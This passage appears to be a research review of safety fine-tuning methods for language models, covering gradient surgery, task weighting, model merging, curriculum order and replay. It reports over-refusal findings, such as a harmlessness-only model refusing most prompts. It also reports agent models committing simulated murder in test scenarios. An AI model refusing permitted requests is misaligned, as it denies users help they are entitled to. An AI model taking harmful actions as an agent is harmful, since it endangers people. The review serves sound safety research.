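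Niu and colleagues trained two models by reinforcement learning on 11,000 prompts, with a safety classifier supplying the reward. They used 1,000 examples of commonsense questions, mathematics and code to compute K. They did not include a plain replay baseline, and the closest comparison is BFPO, a preference method that trains on both safety and general data. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench test how models respond to harmful requests.

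| Model | Method | ASR, HarmBench | ASR, SORRY-Bench | GSM8K | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | None | 7.5% | 34.2% | 75.4% | 96.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | BFPO | 4.2% | 29.7% | 78.3% | 97.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | NSPO | 0.2% | 16.8% | 76.4% | 93.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 13.8% | 41.9% | 81.7% | 94.4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | BFPO | 11.3% | 34.3% | 83.9% | 95.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | NSPO | 0.5% | 19.5% | 82.0% | 94.3% |

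NSPO was much safer than BFPO but scored slightly lower on mathematics and AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness. The two methods use different training algorithms and rewards, so the table does not show how much of the difference is due to the projection.

A separate ablation comes closer, because it keeps the same reinforcement learning algorithm. Without any constraint, the models became safe but lost much of their general ability. A KL penalty for moving away from the original model prevented that loss but also removed much of the safety gain. The projection kept most of the safety and most of the general ability. These experiments used only one penalty strength, so a weaker penalty might have struck a better balance. The main benchmarks again include no test of over-refusal, which matters because a safety classifier would presumably rate any refusal as safe.

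### Surgery compared with weighted training

The nearest thing to a comparison with tuned weights comes from Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives*. Their method, RACO, builds on CAGrad, a form of gradient surgery from 2021. CAGrad starts from a weighted sum g₀ of the objectives' gradients. It then searches within a distance of c‖g₀‖ for the direction that does most for whichever objective is improving least. The resulting step is

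G = g₀ + c‖g₀‖ · G_p/‖G_p‖, where G_p = p₁g₁ + p₂g₂

The search chooses the correction weights p₁ and p₂. RACO then caps each one at the weight the developer gave that objective, to keep the correction from overriding the developer's priorities. However, the correction can still favor the less important objective. For example, with developer weights of 0.8 and 0.2, correction weights of 0.1 and 0.9 become 0.1 and 0.2. The formula then rescales the correction to a fixed length, which keeps the two-to-one ratio in favor of the less important objective.

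RACO is also a way of choosing weights. In the two-parameter example, with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and c = 0.4, the correction goes entirely to safety and raises its weight to 0.44. The safety loss then rises by 0.010 instead of 0.044. PCGrad would have prevented any rise, but RACO is designed to stay closer to the stated weights.

For their safety experiment, Chen and colleagues used pairs of answers from BeaverTails, labeled separately for which answer was more helpful and which was less harmful. They trained instruction-tuned and base versions of Qwen3-4B and Gemma-3-4B at five helpfulness weights from 0.2 to 0.8. One baseline was the weighted sum of the two DPO gradients at the same weights. RACO generally achieved a better trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness on automatic scores, so in these tests the baseline does not seem to have matched RACO's best results at any of the weights.

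The advantage was not uniform. When harmlessness had most of the weight, RACO tended to be slightly less harmless and considerably more helpful than the baselines. When GPT-5.1 judged pairs of answers with priority on harmlessness, it chose RACO's between 43% and 79% of the time, depending on the comparison.

RACO also had an extra setting, c, which Chen and colleagues tuned for each model family, settling on values from 0.4 to 0.8. A larger c can make the update step longer as well as change its direction, so a fair comparison would tune the baseline's learning rate with equal care. The five weights tested are also a coarse grid.

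RACO's convergence theorem is another reason for caution. It shows that any limit point of RACO's training is a critical point (a point with zero gradient) of the original weighted loss, which is also the target of plain weighted training. If both methods trained to convergence, RACO could still reach a better critical point, but it would be solving the same problem. In a short fine-tuning run, the path matters more, and adjusting the weights along the way could help.

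### Selecting compatible data in advance

Gradient surgery needs gradients that ordinary training does not. SafeGrad without the KL loss used twice as much GPU memory-time as plain fine-tuning, and the full version used almost four times as much. OGPSA increased training time by 61%, compared with 125% for replay. NSPO added only 5% to 8% overhead per step compared with the same algorithm without a constraint, because it computes its projection once.

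*Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes OGS, a method that compares gradients before the large model is trained. OGS uses a small model to compute the gradient of each candidate example and compares it with the average gradient on 400 general examples. It favors candidates whose gradients are nearly at right angles to that average, and mixes in general examples on which the new data would otherwise worsen performance. The large model then trains in the usual way.

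The OGS experiments tested medical, legal and financial data, not refusal. The table shows Qwen3-8B's average accuracy when a 0.6-billion-parameter model selected the data.

| Training data | Specialist tasks | General tasks |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 66.0% | 60.3% |
| Random 10% | 51.9% | 69.1% |
| 10% chosen by OGS | 62.1% | 72.1% |

Three quarters of the improvement in general ability over full training came from using less data. Selecting examples by gradient mainly helped the model learn the specialist tasks. In an ablation, replacing the orthogonal examples with random ones while keeping the replay lowered specialist accuracy by 8 points but general accuracy by only 0.3. In theory, orthogonality protects old abilities, so general accuracy should have fallen more than specialist accuracy.

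The small model chose data well enough, even though its rankings of examples correlated only moderately with the large model's (rank correlations of 0.4 to 0.7). Using the large model instead improved accuracy by at most 0.3 points and took 24.5 GPU-hours rather than 1.6. Zhang and colleagues calculate that OGS needs far less compute than surgery, but they did not measure the two side by side, because their baselines were all other data-selection methods.

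A developer could try to protect refusal by choosing translation or coding examples whose gradients are nearly at right angles to the safety gradient. The closest test so far, the low-conflict selection in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, suggests this would help but not be enough. The selection is also fixed before training starts, and OGPSA lost most of its benefit when its reference gradients were never updated.

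## Do task weights or model merging work as well?

Well-chosen fixed task weights match or nearly match more elaborate methods in most published comparisons, but few of these comparisons used large language models and almost none measured refusal. Model merging means training models separately and averaging their parameters. It did slightly better than mixing data in the main safety study, but that study did not measure over-refusal and tuned the merged models more thoroughly than the model trained on mixed data.

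### Setting a weight

A developer can give safety more weight by sampling safety examples more often, by scaling up their loss or, in reinforcement learning, by scaling up the safety reward. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) point out in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* that the first two are the same on average, because a task's share of the examples already acts as its weight in the loss.

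Single batches can still differ a good deal. If safety examples make up 1% of the draws, about half of all batches of 64 contain none. Multiplying their loss by 10 gives them roughly the same average influence as a 10% share, but through fewer, larger updates. Drawing them ten times as often spreads their influence more evenly across batches, but the model sees each one more often and may memorize it.

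Reward coefficients are less predictable. If only harmful prompts earn the safety reward, doubling its coefficient should act like doubling the loss on those prompts, unless the algorithm divides each reward by the spread of rewards among answers to the same prompt. That division cancels the coefficient. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) describes GDPO, which normalizes each reward separately before adding them up, so a coefficient applied after normalization still has an effect.

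A weight can change the kind of refusal as well as how often the model refuses. In one example from the RACO experiments, Chen and colleagues gave two versions of Qwen3-4B a sexually explicit request. The version trained with a harmlessness weight of 0.8 simply refused. The version with a weight of 0.5 declined to write explicit content and offered a romantic scene instead.

### Weights that adapt during training

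Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, proposed adjusting the weights to control the length of each task's gradient. The method minimizes

Σᵢ | Gᵢ − Ḡ rᵢ^α |

where Gᵢ is the length of task i's weighted gradient and Ḡ is the average length. The ratio rᵢ compares the fraction of its starting loss that the task still has with the average over tasks, so it is low for a task that the model learns quickly. If α is 0, all the weighted gradients end up equally long. A larger α gives longer gradients to tasks that are lagging behind.

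With two tasks and α = 0, this offers the same first-order protection as PCGrad. When the gradients are the same length, the break-even weight is at most one half, so neither loss rises. With α above 0, safety can lose that protection if the model quickly learns to refuse its training prompts.

Uncertainty weighting, which Kendall, Gal and Cipolla introduced in 2018, learns a noise level σᵢ for each task and minimizes

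Σᵢ [ Lᵢ / (2σᵢ²) + log σᵢ ]

For a given loss Lᵢ, the best σᵢ² equals Lᵢ, so the task's weight settles at 1/(2Lᵢ), and a task with a low loss gets a high weight. The safety weight would therefore keep growing as the model fitted the refusal data, whether or not the model needed more refusals.

Another method, MGDA, picks the shortest weighted average of the gradients. *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding–Generation Trade-off?* (2026) notes the drawback that when one gradient is much longer than the other, the shorter one gets nearly all the weight. For perpendicular gradients of length 1 and 0.1, the shorter one gets 99%. A model that already refuses well has a short safety gradient, so MGDA could give most of the weight to safety even though the model has nearly finished learning it.

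### A weight tied to a harm limit

None of these rules takes account of how much harm is acceptable. *Safe RLHF* (2023) does, by training two scoring models from human judgments: a reward model for helpfulness, r, and a cost model for harmfulness, c. The goal is to maximize the average reward while keeping the average cost at or below a limit d. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) writes the combined objective as

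E[ r(x, y) − λ(c(x, y) − d) ]

Training alternates between updating the model and updating the multiplier λ. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025), which extends the method to models that process images, gives the rule as

ln λₖ₊₁ = ln λₖ + α λₖ J

where J is a moving average of the cost, measured relative to the limit, and α is a learning rate. The multiplier rises while the average cost exceeds the limit and falls once it drops below. Because the method divides the whole loss by 1 + λ, reward has a weight of 1/(1 + λ) and cost has λ/(1 + λ). If λ rises from 1 to 4, the weight on cost goes from 50% to 80%.

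A harm limit helps with over-refusal because training stops rewarding extra caution once the model meets the limit. By contrast, in *Gradient-Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025), a model trained only on a harmlessness reward refused most prompts, which gave it the best harmlessness score and the worst helpfulness score of the methods compared.

However, the limit applies to the average cost, which is a problem when safety varies by task type. Suppose the limit is 0, and 90% of prompts are chat, with an average cost of −2, while 10% are translation, with an average of +5. The overall average is −1.3, so λ falls even though translation is well over the limit. A separate limit and multiplier for each task type would prevent this. According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026), one successor, HC-RLHF, replaces the limit on the average with a high-confidence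 guarantee, and another, RAD, constrains the whole distribution of costs.

### The case for fixed weights

Two papers from 2022 argued that specialized methods such as PCGrad, GradNorm and MGDA looked good mainly because researchers compared them with poorly tuned baselines.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, gave every task a weight of 1 instead of tuning the weights, and added standard safeguards against overfitting, such as dropout and early stopping. They tested this on overlapping handwritten digits, 40 attributes of celebrity faces, street scenes, and simulated robot tasks with reinforcement learning. No specialized method consistently beat equal weights. On the faces, PCGrad took about 35 times as long to train as equal weights. With 50 robot tasks, a run with equal weights took about 15 hours, while PCGrad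 and MGDA needed more than a week. Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialized methods work partly by limiting overfitting, which the standard safeguards also do with less computation.

Xin and colleagues trained small translation models, with about 120 million parameters, from English into French plus one other language: Chinese, German or Romanian. For each pair, they varied the task weights by trying nine sampling shares for French, from 10% to 90%, at six learning rates. The best of these runs form a trade-off curve, on which one language can improve only at the other's expense. With Chinese and German, every specialized method gave results on this curve, so some fixed weight could have produced the same result. The adaptive weights barely changed in most runs.

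Romanian is the closest parallel to safety data because it had only 0.6 million examples, compared with 41 million for French. The best models on both languages were trained on a fixed mix of roughly 30% Romanian and 70% French. The specialized methods chose nearly equal weights and did significantly worse on new text. But Romanian made up only 1.5% of the examples, so sampling in proportion to the data would also have been far from the best mix.

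Xin and colleagues found that changing which three learning rates they tried moved the best score six to seven times as much as changing the random seed. Researchers who compare safety methods using one learning rate and three seeds could therefore easily mistake a tuning difference for a better method. Xin and colleagues also found that the computing time required for separate task gradients was better used on a deeper model. A model four times as deep ran at about the same speed as the small model with those gradients, and it gave better trade-offs everywhere on the curve.

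### Replies to the critique

Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning*, proved that fixed task weights cannot, in general, reach every good trade-off. They studied linear networks whose shared layer is too narrow to fit all the tasks. With three tasks and a shared layer of width 1, the achievable results form four curved surfaces, and a balanced solution can lie in a valley where two or more of them meet. Any fixed set of task weights then favors a point higher up on one of the surfaces.

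This failure occurs only when capacity is limited and there are at least three tasks. If the shared layer is wide enough, one solution is best for every task, and training with any positive weights reaches it. With only two tasks, the best trade-offs all lie on one surface. A developer balancing overall safety against overall helpfulness might therefore never encounter the problem, but one balancing refusal in chat, translation and coding could, if language models resemble these linear networks closely enough.

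Gama and Grassi (2025) argued in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization* that the 2022 tests had been too easy. They made the tests harder, for instance by adding a third task and more object classes to the street scenes. Most of the specialized methods they had shortlisted then clearly beat equal weights. But when they trained again with the weights fixed at their averages from a specialized run, most of the advantage disappeared. The table shows performance relative to training a separate model for each task, so higher is better.

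| Problem | Equal weights | Fixed weights from a specialized run | Best specialized method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (classify one, redraw the other) | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Street scenes (three tasks) | −5.3% | +0.1% | +0.6% |
| Molecules (11 properties) | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

The two sides therefore disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Equal weights can fail badly, and good fixed weights nearly match the specialized methods but take a lot of compute to find. They can also be unstable. On the molecules, weights taken from a run with a different learning rate gave results between about −50% and −95%. *AutoScale* (Yang, Ikemura and colleagues, 2025) found that good weights tend to make the tasks' gradients similar in length, and it uses this and related measures to set the weights with less compute.

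### Tests on language models

Early evidence from Anthropic suggests that ordinary mixing can work. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that alignment training improved performance on almost all language benchmarks and was fully compatible with training for Python coding and summarization. *Constitutional AI* (2022) explains that Anthropic collected helpfulness and harmlessness judgments separately, using adversarial prompts for harmlessness, and trained some models on helpfulness data alone and others on both. The models trained on both were significantly more harmless. However, good benchmark scores don't rule out over-refusal.

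Recent results on interference between ordinary tasks are mixed. *Can One Adapted Model Do It All?* (2026) compared one model fine-tuned on several customer-support tasks with a separate model for each task. For 12 of 13 models, the average scores differed by at most 2.5 points. The exception was Qwen3-1.7B, which scored 64.5 with separate training and 58.0 with joint training. If larger models lose this little from plain mixing, better task weights can recover only a small loss.

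*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) found more room for improvement in reinforcement learning, where applying gradient surgery separately to each module of the network raised average scores over naive mixing by 4.3 points in a Qwen model and 4.5 in a Llama model. This method also beat model merging on instruction following and chat. Surgery on the whole gradient did worse, sometimes worse than naive mixing. The gains over naive mixing don't contradict Xin and colleagues, because naive mixing doesn't tune the task weights.

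Adaptive weights also seem to settle quickly in language models, as they did in *FIRM* (2025), which uses MGDA to balance helpfulness and harmlessness. A short trial run might therefore be enough to find a fixed weight, although the right weight could change with the data or the model.

### Fixed weights, PCGrad and merging side by side

The most direct recent comparison comes from outside safety. *Do Understanding and Generation Fight?* (Rao and Rachuri, 2026) used DPO on the 1- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Janus-Pro, a model that both answers questions about images and generates them, to train the two abilities together.

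In the larger version, the cosine between the two gradients averaged −0.0001 and was negative in 47.5% of batches, so there was no real conflict in direction. But the gradient for generating images was about 14 times as large as the gradient for understanding them. The DPO loss sums over tokens, and an image takes 576 tokens while a text answer takes only about 30 to 100.

The table shows how much each method changed the larger model's scores. The understanding score runs from 0 to 6, and the generation score measures how well an image matches its description.

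| Training | Change in understanding | Change in generation |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding data only | +0.26 | −0.05 |
| Both, equal weights | −0.01 | +0.06 |
| Both, PCGrad | +0.02 | −0.15 |
| Both, adaptive weights | +0.01 | +0.15 |
| Both, fixed weight based on length | +0.04 | −0.18 |
| Both, fixed weight of 0.93 on understanding | +0.03 | −0.13 |
| Separate training, then averaging | −0.01 | Not comparable |

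The adaptive weights settled at about 0.93 on understanding by step 200, close to the 0.92 that token counts alone would give. Adaptive weighting therefore had no visible advantage over a fixed weight calculated in advance. There was also almost no gradient conflict for PCGrad to remove.

However, no method of combining the tasks kept more than a small part of the 0.26-point gain from training on understanding alone, and the differences between the methods were not statistically significant. The model learned almost nothing from the generation data, even when trained on it alone, so that task's longer gradient was mostly noise. Refusals are much easier to learn, so safety training may behave differently.

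The point about length probably also applies to safety data, because refusals tend to be short. Under Rao and Rachuri's formula, 30-token refusals mixed with 400-token ordinary answers would need about 93% of the weight to have equal influence. That much weight could cause severe over-refusal, so equal gradient length is a poor goal in itself. The calculation is still useful for checking whether safety data with a nominal 10% share has 10% of the influence.

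### Averaging separately trained models

Merging postpones the choice of weights until after training. A developer trains one model on safety data and another on general data, both from the same starting point, and then averages their parameters:

θ_merged = α θ_safety + (1 − α) θ_general

If each model took only one small step from θ₀, the merged model would be θ₀ − η[α g_safety + (1 − α) g_general], the same step as training on a weighted mixture. Merging differs from mixing only because the models train separately for many steps, during which neither model's gradients are affected by the other task. Merging lets a developer try many values of α after just two training runs, whereas Xin and colleagues trained 54 models to trace each of their curves.

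In Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024), in *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, the researchers compared the two approaches in English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Arabic and Russian. They started from an 8-billion-parameter model, Aya 23, that had no specific safety training, and trained it on mixtures with 0%, 15% or 100% safety data. They then merged the 0% and 100% models using four methods:

- Linear merging takes a weighted average of the parameters.
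- SLERP moves from one model to the other along an arc instead of a straight line.
- TIES drops small parameter changes and, where the models disagree on the direction of a change, keeps only those that match the majority sign.
- DARE-TIES randomly drops some of the changes before applying TIES.

Each cell below gives the reduction in harmful answers relative to the starting model, then the share of general prompts on which GPT-4 preferred the new model's answer.

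| Model | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0% safety data | 41.4% / 70.0% | 39.2% / 70.7% |
| 15% safety data | 56.6% / 67.4% | 54.7% / 71.0% |
| 100% safety data | 64.4% / 64.8% | 68.2% / 75.0% |
| Linear merge | 49.1% / 76.0% | 48.6% / 75.0% |
| SLERP merge | 58.2% / 72.6% | 57.8% / 78.0% |
| TIES merge | 45.2% / 74.9% | 65.1% / 63.6% |
| DARE-TIES merge | 56.1% / 70.0% | 55.9% / 78.5% |

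The headline improvements over mixing, about 10 points in safety and 8 in general performance, come from different merges, and each came with a loss of more than 7 points on the other measure. Only SLERP beat the 15% mixture on both measures at both stages, and its safety advantage was 2 to 3 points. After supervised training, that advantage came from Hindi and French. In Hindi, the reduction in harm grew from 47% to 65%. In the other four languages, the SLERP model was slightly less safe than the mixture.

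Aakanksha and colleagues also gave merging an advantage by searching over several merging coefficients while using only one mixture, with 15% safety data, as the baseline. A mixture with 30% or 50% safety data might have matched SLERP.

The DPO results raise another doubt. The model trained only on safety data beat the 15% mixture on both measures, so these tests showed little trade-off for merging to solve. The general prompts may have been too ordinary to show a loss in general performance from safety training, and the study did not measure refusals of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

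### Safety data in every branch

Aakanksha and colleagues also trained a separate model for each language, each on 15% safety data, and merged them using TIES. This reduced harm by up to 6.6 points more than training on a single multilingual mixture, and improved general performance by up to 3.8 points. When they used TIES to merge a safety-only model with a general-only one, also after supervised training, the result was 11.4 points worse than mixing the data. The two comparisons also differed in the number of models and the languages in each, but the contrast suggests that merging works better when every model is trained with its own safety data.

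Merging three language branches gave better results than merging six, by about 2 points in safety and 6 in general performance. Distributing safety data over separate models for chat, translation and coding might work similarly, but task types differ from languages.

### Separating conflicting data before training

*Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (Choi and Kim, 2026) presents MERIT, a method that uses gradient conflict to decide which datasets to train on separately. MERIT computes an average gradient for each dataset from up to 200 examples and compares all pairs by cosine similarity. It then finds the main axes of disagreement and splits the datasets along them into two, four or eight groups of similar size. It trains a separate copy of the model on each group and averages the copies, weighting each by the number of tokens it was trained on.

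Choi and Kim prove that if the models stay in a region where the loss is shaped like a bowl, the merged model's loss is at most the average of the separate models' losses:

L(Σₖ wₖθₖ) ≤ Σₖ wₖ L(θₖ)

This does not show that merging beats joint training; that claim has to be tested. The table gives average scores on eight benchmarks for two 3-billion-parameter models.

| Training | Images and text (136 tasks) | Text only (66 tasks) |
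|---|---|---|
| None | 53.7 | 56.7 |
| Joint, one pass | 54.3 | 57.6 |
| Joint, two passes | 54.7 | 58.3 |
| Best random split, then merging | 54.6 | 58.3 |
| Best MERIT split, then merging | 57.0 | 58.4 |

Splitting the data by gradient conflict clearly helped with images. About four fifths of the gain over one pass of joint training came from two benchmarks. On one, which tests open-ended answers, joint training cut the score from 53.2 to 41.9, while MERIT kept it at 52.0. With text only, MERIT scored just 0.1 points higher than a random split, so gradient conflict gave Choi and Kim almost no useful information about how to divide the data.

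The merged image model stayed 2.4 to 2.9 times closer to the starting model than the jointly trained one did. It fitted the training data less well but did better on new tasks. If the same holds for safety training, a model that already refuses well might keep more of its refusal through task training, but one learning to refuse for the first time might learn less.

### Harmful and harmless examples in separate branches

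Splitting the training data in a way that suits other tasks could work badly for refusal. If a method like MERIT puts refusals in one branch and helpful answers in another because their gradients differ, neither branch is trained on the contrast between harmful requests and their harmless look-alikes. One branch learns to refuse more and the other to answer more, and averaging them may only move the threshold for refusing. Keeping each harmful example in the same branch as its harmless look-alikes would avoid this.

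No merging result here tests that prediction, because Choi and Kim measured general abilities and Aakanksha and colleagues did not measure over-refusal. The nearest evidence comes from Reflection, where refusals of both harmful and harmless requests fell after distillation, as they would if the threshold had moved. A proper test would merge the same branches at several values of α, measure both kinds of refusal, and compare the results with mixtures tuned just as carefully.

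## Does the order of safety and task data matter?

Order changed the results in most of the experiments that varied it, but the best order depended on the training data and the behavior being tested. The clearest practical result is that mixing general data with safety data from the start of fine-tuning protected a model's abilities and kept its behavior safe, whereas adding the general data afterwards undid the safe behavior.

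"Order" covers three choices: whether safety examples run from easy to hard, whether safety training comes before or after helpfulness training, and how early in training to introduce safety data. None of the experiments compared safety data in one task type with the same amount spread over several.

### Easy examples first

A curriculum is a deliberate order of training examples. Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, built one for DPO, using pairs that combine a harmful prompt with a safe and an unsafe answer. Their method, Staged-Competence, has the model answer each prompt before any safety training and then computes a margin:

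m = cos(e(ŷ), e(y⁺)) − cos(e(ŷ), e(y⁻))

Here ŷ is the model's own answer, y⁺ and y⁻ are the safe and unsafe answers, and e converts a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If the margin is high, the model already answers much like the safe example, so the pair is easy. If it is low or negative, the model's answer is closer to the unsafe one. Training then has three steps:

1. Sort the pairs from easiest to hardest and split them into three equal buckets, one for each stage of training.
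2. Within a stage, draw batches from a pool that starts with the easiest 1% of the bucket and grows. After a fraction s of the stage, the pool holds roughly the easiest √s of the bucket, so it reaches half the bucket after a quarter of the steps.
3. At the end of each stage, replace DPO's frozen reference copy with the current model.

The last step matters because a pair the model has already learned contributes little to the DPO loss. Updating the reference resets the comparison to zero, so every pair produces a sizeable gradient again and the model can move further from its starting point.

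Kumar and colleagues trained three models on about 7,400 pairs each, using three random seeds. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that got a harmful response, averaged over three benchmarks whose prompts differ from the training data. The averages are calculated from the published rates.

| Training | Llama-3-8B | Qwen3-8B | Yi-1.5-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | 22.2% | 38.1% | 10.3% | 23.5% |
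| Fixed easy-to-hard order | 16.5% | 34.5% | 7.0% | 19.3% |
| Growing pool only | 18.3% | 18.8% | 4.6% | 13.9% |
| Three stages with updated reference, random order within each | 18.3% | 34.1% | 4.8% | 19.1% |
| Staged-Competence | 13.9% | 13.3% | 2.6% | 9.9% |

Ordering alone accounts for 4.2 of the 13.6 points gained. The growing pool contributed more on average, but nearly all of its advantage over a fixed order came from Qwen, and the fixed order worked better on Llama.

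The growing pool also changes how often the model sees each pair. Let d be a pair's position in the ranking, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest. If batches are drawn evenly from the pool, the pair appears about 2(1 − d) times as often as under ordinary shuffling, so the easiest pairs appear twice as often and the hardest almost never. In experiments by Gupta, Shah and Zhang, the opposite approach of selecting the hardest prompts made models more cautious. Some of the gain may come from avoiding hard or badly labeled pairs, whatever the order. Kumar and colleagues did not test the same frequencies in random order, which would separate the effect of frequency from that of order, or a hard-to-easy run, which would show whether the direction matters.

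Staged-Competence reduced harmful responses by more percentage points in categories of harm that were rare in training. These categories, which each made up less than 5% of the training prompts, supplied 39% of the test prompts. Harmful responses fell from 29.7% to 7.5% in the rare categories and from 16.5% to 4.4% in the common ones. The relative reductions were almost the same, about 75% and 73%, so the method seems to have worked about equally well on both groups.

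The models refused fewer than 2% of XSTest's harmless prompts, so these gains do not seem to come from refusing everything. The models did slightly worse on general knowledge, scoring 0.9 to 3.0 points lower on MMLU than after ordinary DPO.

Gains are likely to be much smaller for models that already refuse well. The main experiments started from models whose safety training had been deliberately removed. When Kumar and colleagues repeated the training on the original models, ordinary DPO already left harmful responses at 6.7% or less on every benchmark. The largest improvement was from 6.7% to 3.8%, in a single run.

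Clean data can also matter more than order. Kumar and colleagues kept 10,931 of 92,840 pairs from two public datasets, because in one of them 82% of the supposedly preferable answers were unsafe. When they trained Llama on a larger, noisier set drawn from BeaverTails, it gave harmful responses to 72.2% of prompts with random order and 65.6% with Staged-Competence. With the smaller, cleaner set, the rate was 22.2% even in random order. For Qwen trained on the noisy set, however, Staged-Competence cut the rate from 58.5% to 23.2%.

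All of this training used only safety pairs, with no translation, coding or summarization data. In a multi-task mixture, ranking examples by margin could sort them by task instead of difficulty. If a model already refuses in chat but not in translation, the chat refusals would come first and the translation refusals last. The growing pool would then rarely include the hardest translation requests, which may be the most useful for training. Ranking difficulty separately within each task type would at least stop one task's examples from crowding out another's.

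### Safety before or after helpfulness

Reversing the order of safety and helpfulness training has had opposite effects depending on the training data. In *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion*, Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a Llama-3 model with DPO in two stages, one for each objective. They compared ordinary safety data with data from their own method, MORA, which rewrites each safety prompt to combine a harmful request with an unrelated harmless one. One example asks how to get a car illegally towed and then asks about a technique used in therapy. The preferred answer is whichever of the model's safe answers a reward model scores highest, so the model learns to refuse the harmful request and help with the harmless one.

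In the table, the harmless rate is the share of harmful prompts from AdvBench that got a safe answer. The starting model has a helpfulness win rate of 50%.

| Training | Harmless rate | Helpfulness win rate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, safety only | 90.4% | 35.9% | 63.1 |
| DPO, helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% | 57.9 |
| DPO, safety then helpfulness | 56.5% | 72.3% | 64.4 |
| DPO, helpfulness then safety | 75.1% | 62.4% | 68.7 |
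| MORA, safety then helpfulness | 99.3% | 73.2% | 86.25 |
| MORA, helpfulness then safety | 99.8% | 64.4% | 82.09 |

With both MORA and plain DPO, the model did better on whichever objective came last. Under MORA, ending with helpfulness instead of safety lowered harmlessness by only half a point and raised helpfulness by 9 points, so putting safety first gave the better average. Under plain DPO, the same change lowered harmlessness by 19 points and raised helpfulness by 10, so putting safety last gave the better average.

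*OrthAlign* (2025) reports a similar reversal for a method that keeps the updates for different objectives at right angles. The method's average score was 79.6 with safety first and 77.3 with helpfulness first. Training on safety first therefore seems to work well when later helpfulness training does not weaken what the model learned about safety.

The choice of safety data may matter more than the order. In another experiment, Huang and colleagues trained for helpfulness first, then on ordinary safety data with up to 5,000 MORA examples added. The helpfulness win rate reached 73% with harmlessness above 97%, nearly matching the safety-first result.

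Training on both objectives at once gave MORA 96.5% on harmlessness and 79.1% on helpfulness, an average of 87.8 (the paper prints 86.67), which is slightly better than either order. Plain DPO on mixed data averaged 63.6, slightly worse than either order. AdvBench's harmful requests are blunt, and none of these tests measures how often the models refuse harmless requests that merely sound dangerous.

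### Which training lasts

Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, found that safety training was far more durable than helpfulness training in tool use. Plaut trained four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters with DPO on half of 144 simulated tasks and tested them on the other half. The persistence of safety training is

[S(safety, then helpfulness) − S(helpfulness only)] / [S(safety only) − S(helpfulness only)]

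where S is the safety score after each kind of training. A value of 1 means that later helpfulness training did no damage, and 0 means that it erased the earlier gain. The persistence of helpfulness is defined in the same way, with the roles reversed. On average, 84% of the safety gain survived helpfulness training, but only 4% to 11% of the helpfulness gain survived safety training, depending on a DPO setting.

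The same formula gives nearly the opposite result for Huang and colleagues' plain DPO runs. Their models kept about 35% of their safety gain after helpfulness training, and 64% of their helpfulness gain after safety training.

The difference may arise because most of Plaut's tasks do not call for refusal. In a typical task, a user asks an agent to raise a patient's dose without saying by how much, and the safe response is to check before acting. Identifying what is missing and offering clear options typically scores 2 out of 3 for helpfulness, whereas a total refusal scores 0. Helpfulness training would therefore do much less to remove the habit of checking than the habit of refusing. Plaut also could not rule out that the helpfulness training was simply weak.

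Training on both objectives together brought no special benefit here either. Across all training configurations, gains in safety came with losses in helpfulness (R² = 0.77), and the jointly trained models fell on the same trend line. But joint training had far fewer usable pairs, so this was not an entirely fair test of mixing.

### General data during or after safety training

Replay tests mixing from the start more directly. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 9,963 answers that Claude Opus had written in line with a philosophy of impermanence. They aimed to make the model less self-interested. They measured its accuracy on GPQA, a graduate-level science test, and how often it committed murder in simulated scenarios where it acted as an agent.

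The fine-tuning made the model behave far better but reduced its accuracy. To restore accuracy, de la Fuente and Conmy used Qwen's own answers to general prompts as replay data. In the mixed version, 2,956 of these answers made up about 23% of the training examples.

| Training | GPQA accuracy | Simulated murder rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | about 40–46% |
| Behavior data only | 48% | 5.3% |
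| Behavior data and replay, mixed from the start | 68.7% | 5.4% |
| Behavior data, then replay | 71.2% | 48% |

Both uses of replay restored accuracy, but only mixing kept the good behavior.

The comparison is inexact because the later-replay result comes from an older, separate run. Another table in the same paper lists that run's murder rate as 35%, not 48%. Even 35% is more than six times the three-seed average for mixed replay, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. The test also measured harmful actions, so it supports mixing for refusal only by analogy.

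The source of the replay answers also mattered. When Claude Sonnet answered the same prompts instead of Qwen, GPQA accuracy was only 39%, although the model still behaved well. This may help explain why replaying UltraFeedback, whose answers come from other models, worked so poorly for Sun and colleagues. Developers who add general data to protect a model's abilities might do better to have that model write the answers.

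Mixing may not protect the behavior from later training. De la Fuente and Conmy trained two finished models further on harmless general data. The model that had received only fine-tuning lost up to 88% of its improvement in behavior. The model that had also trained on synthetic documents about the philosophy before fine-tuning lost at most 39%. Each result comes from a single run, but together they suggest that introducing safety data before fine-tuning can make the resulting behavior more durable.

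### Safety data during pretraining

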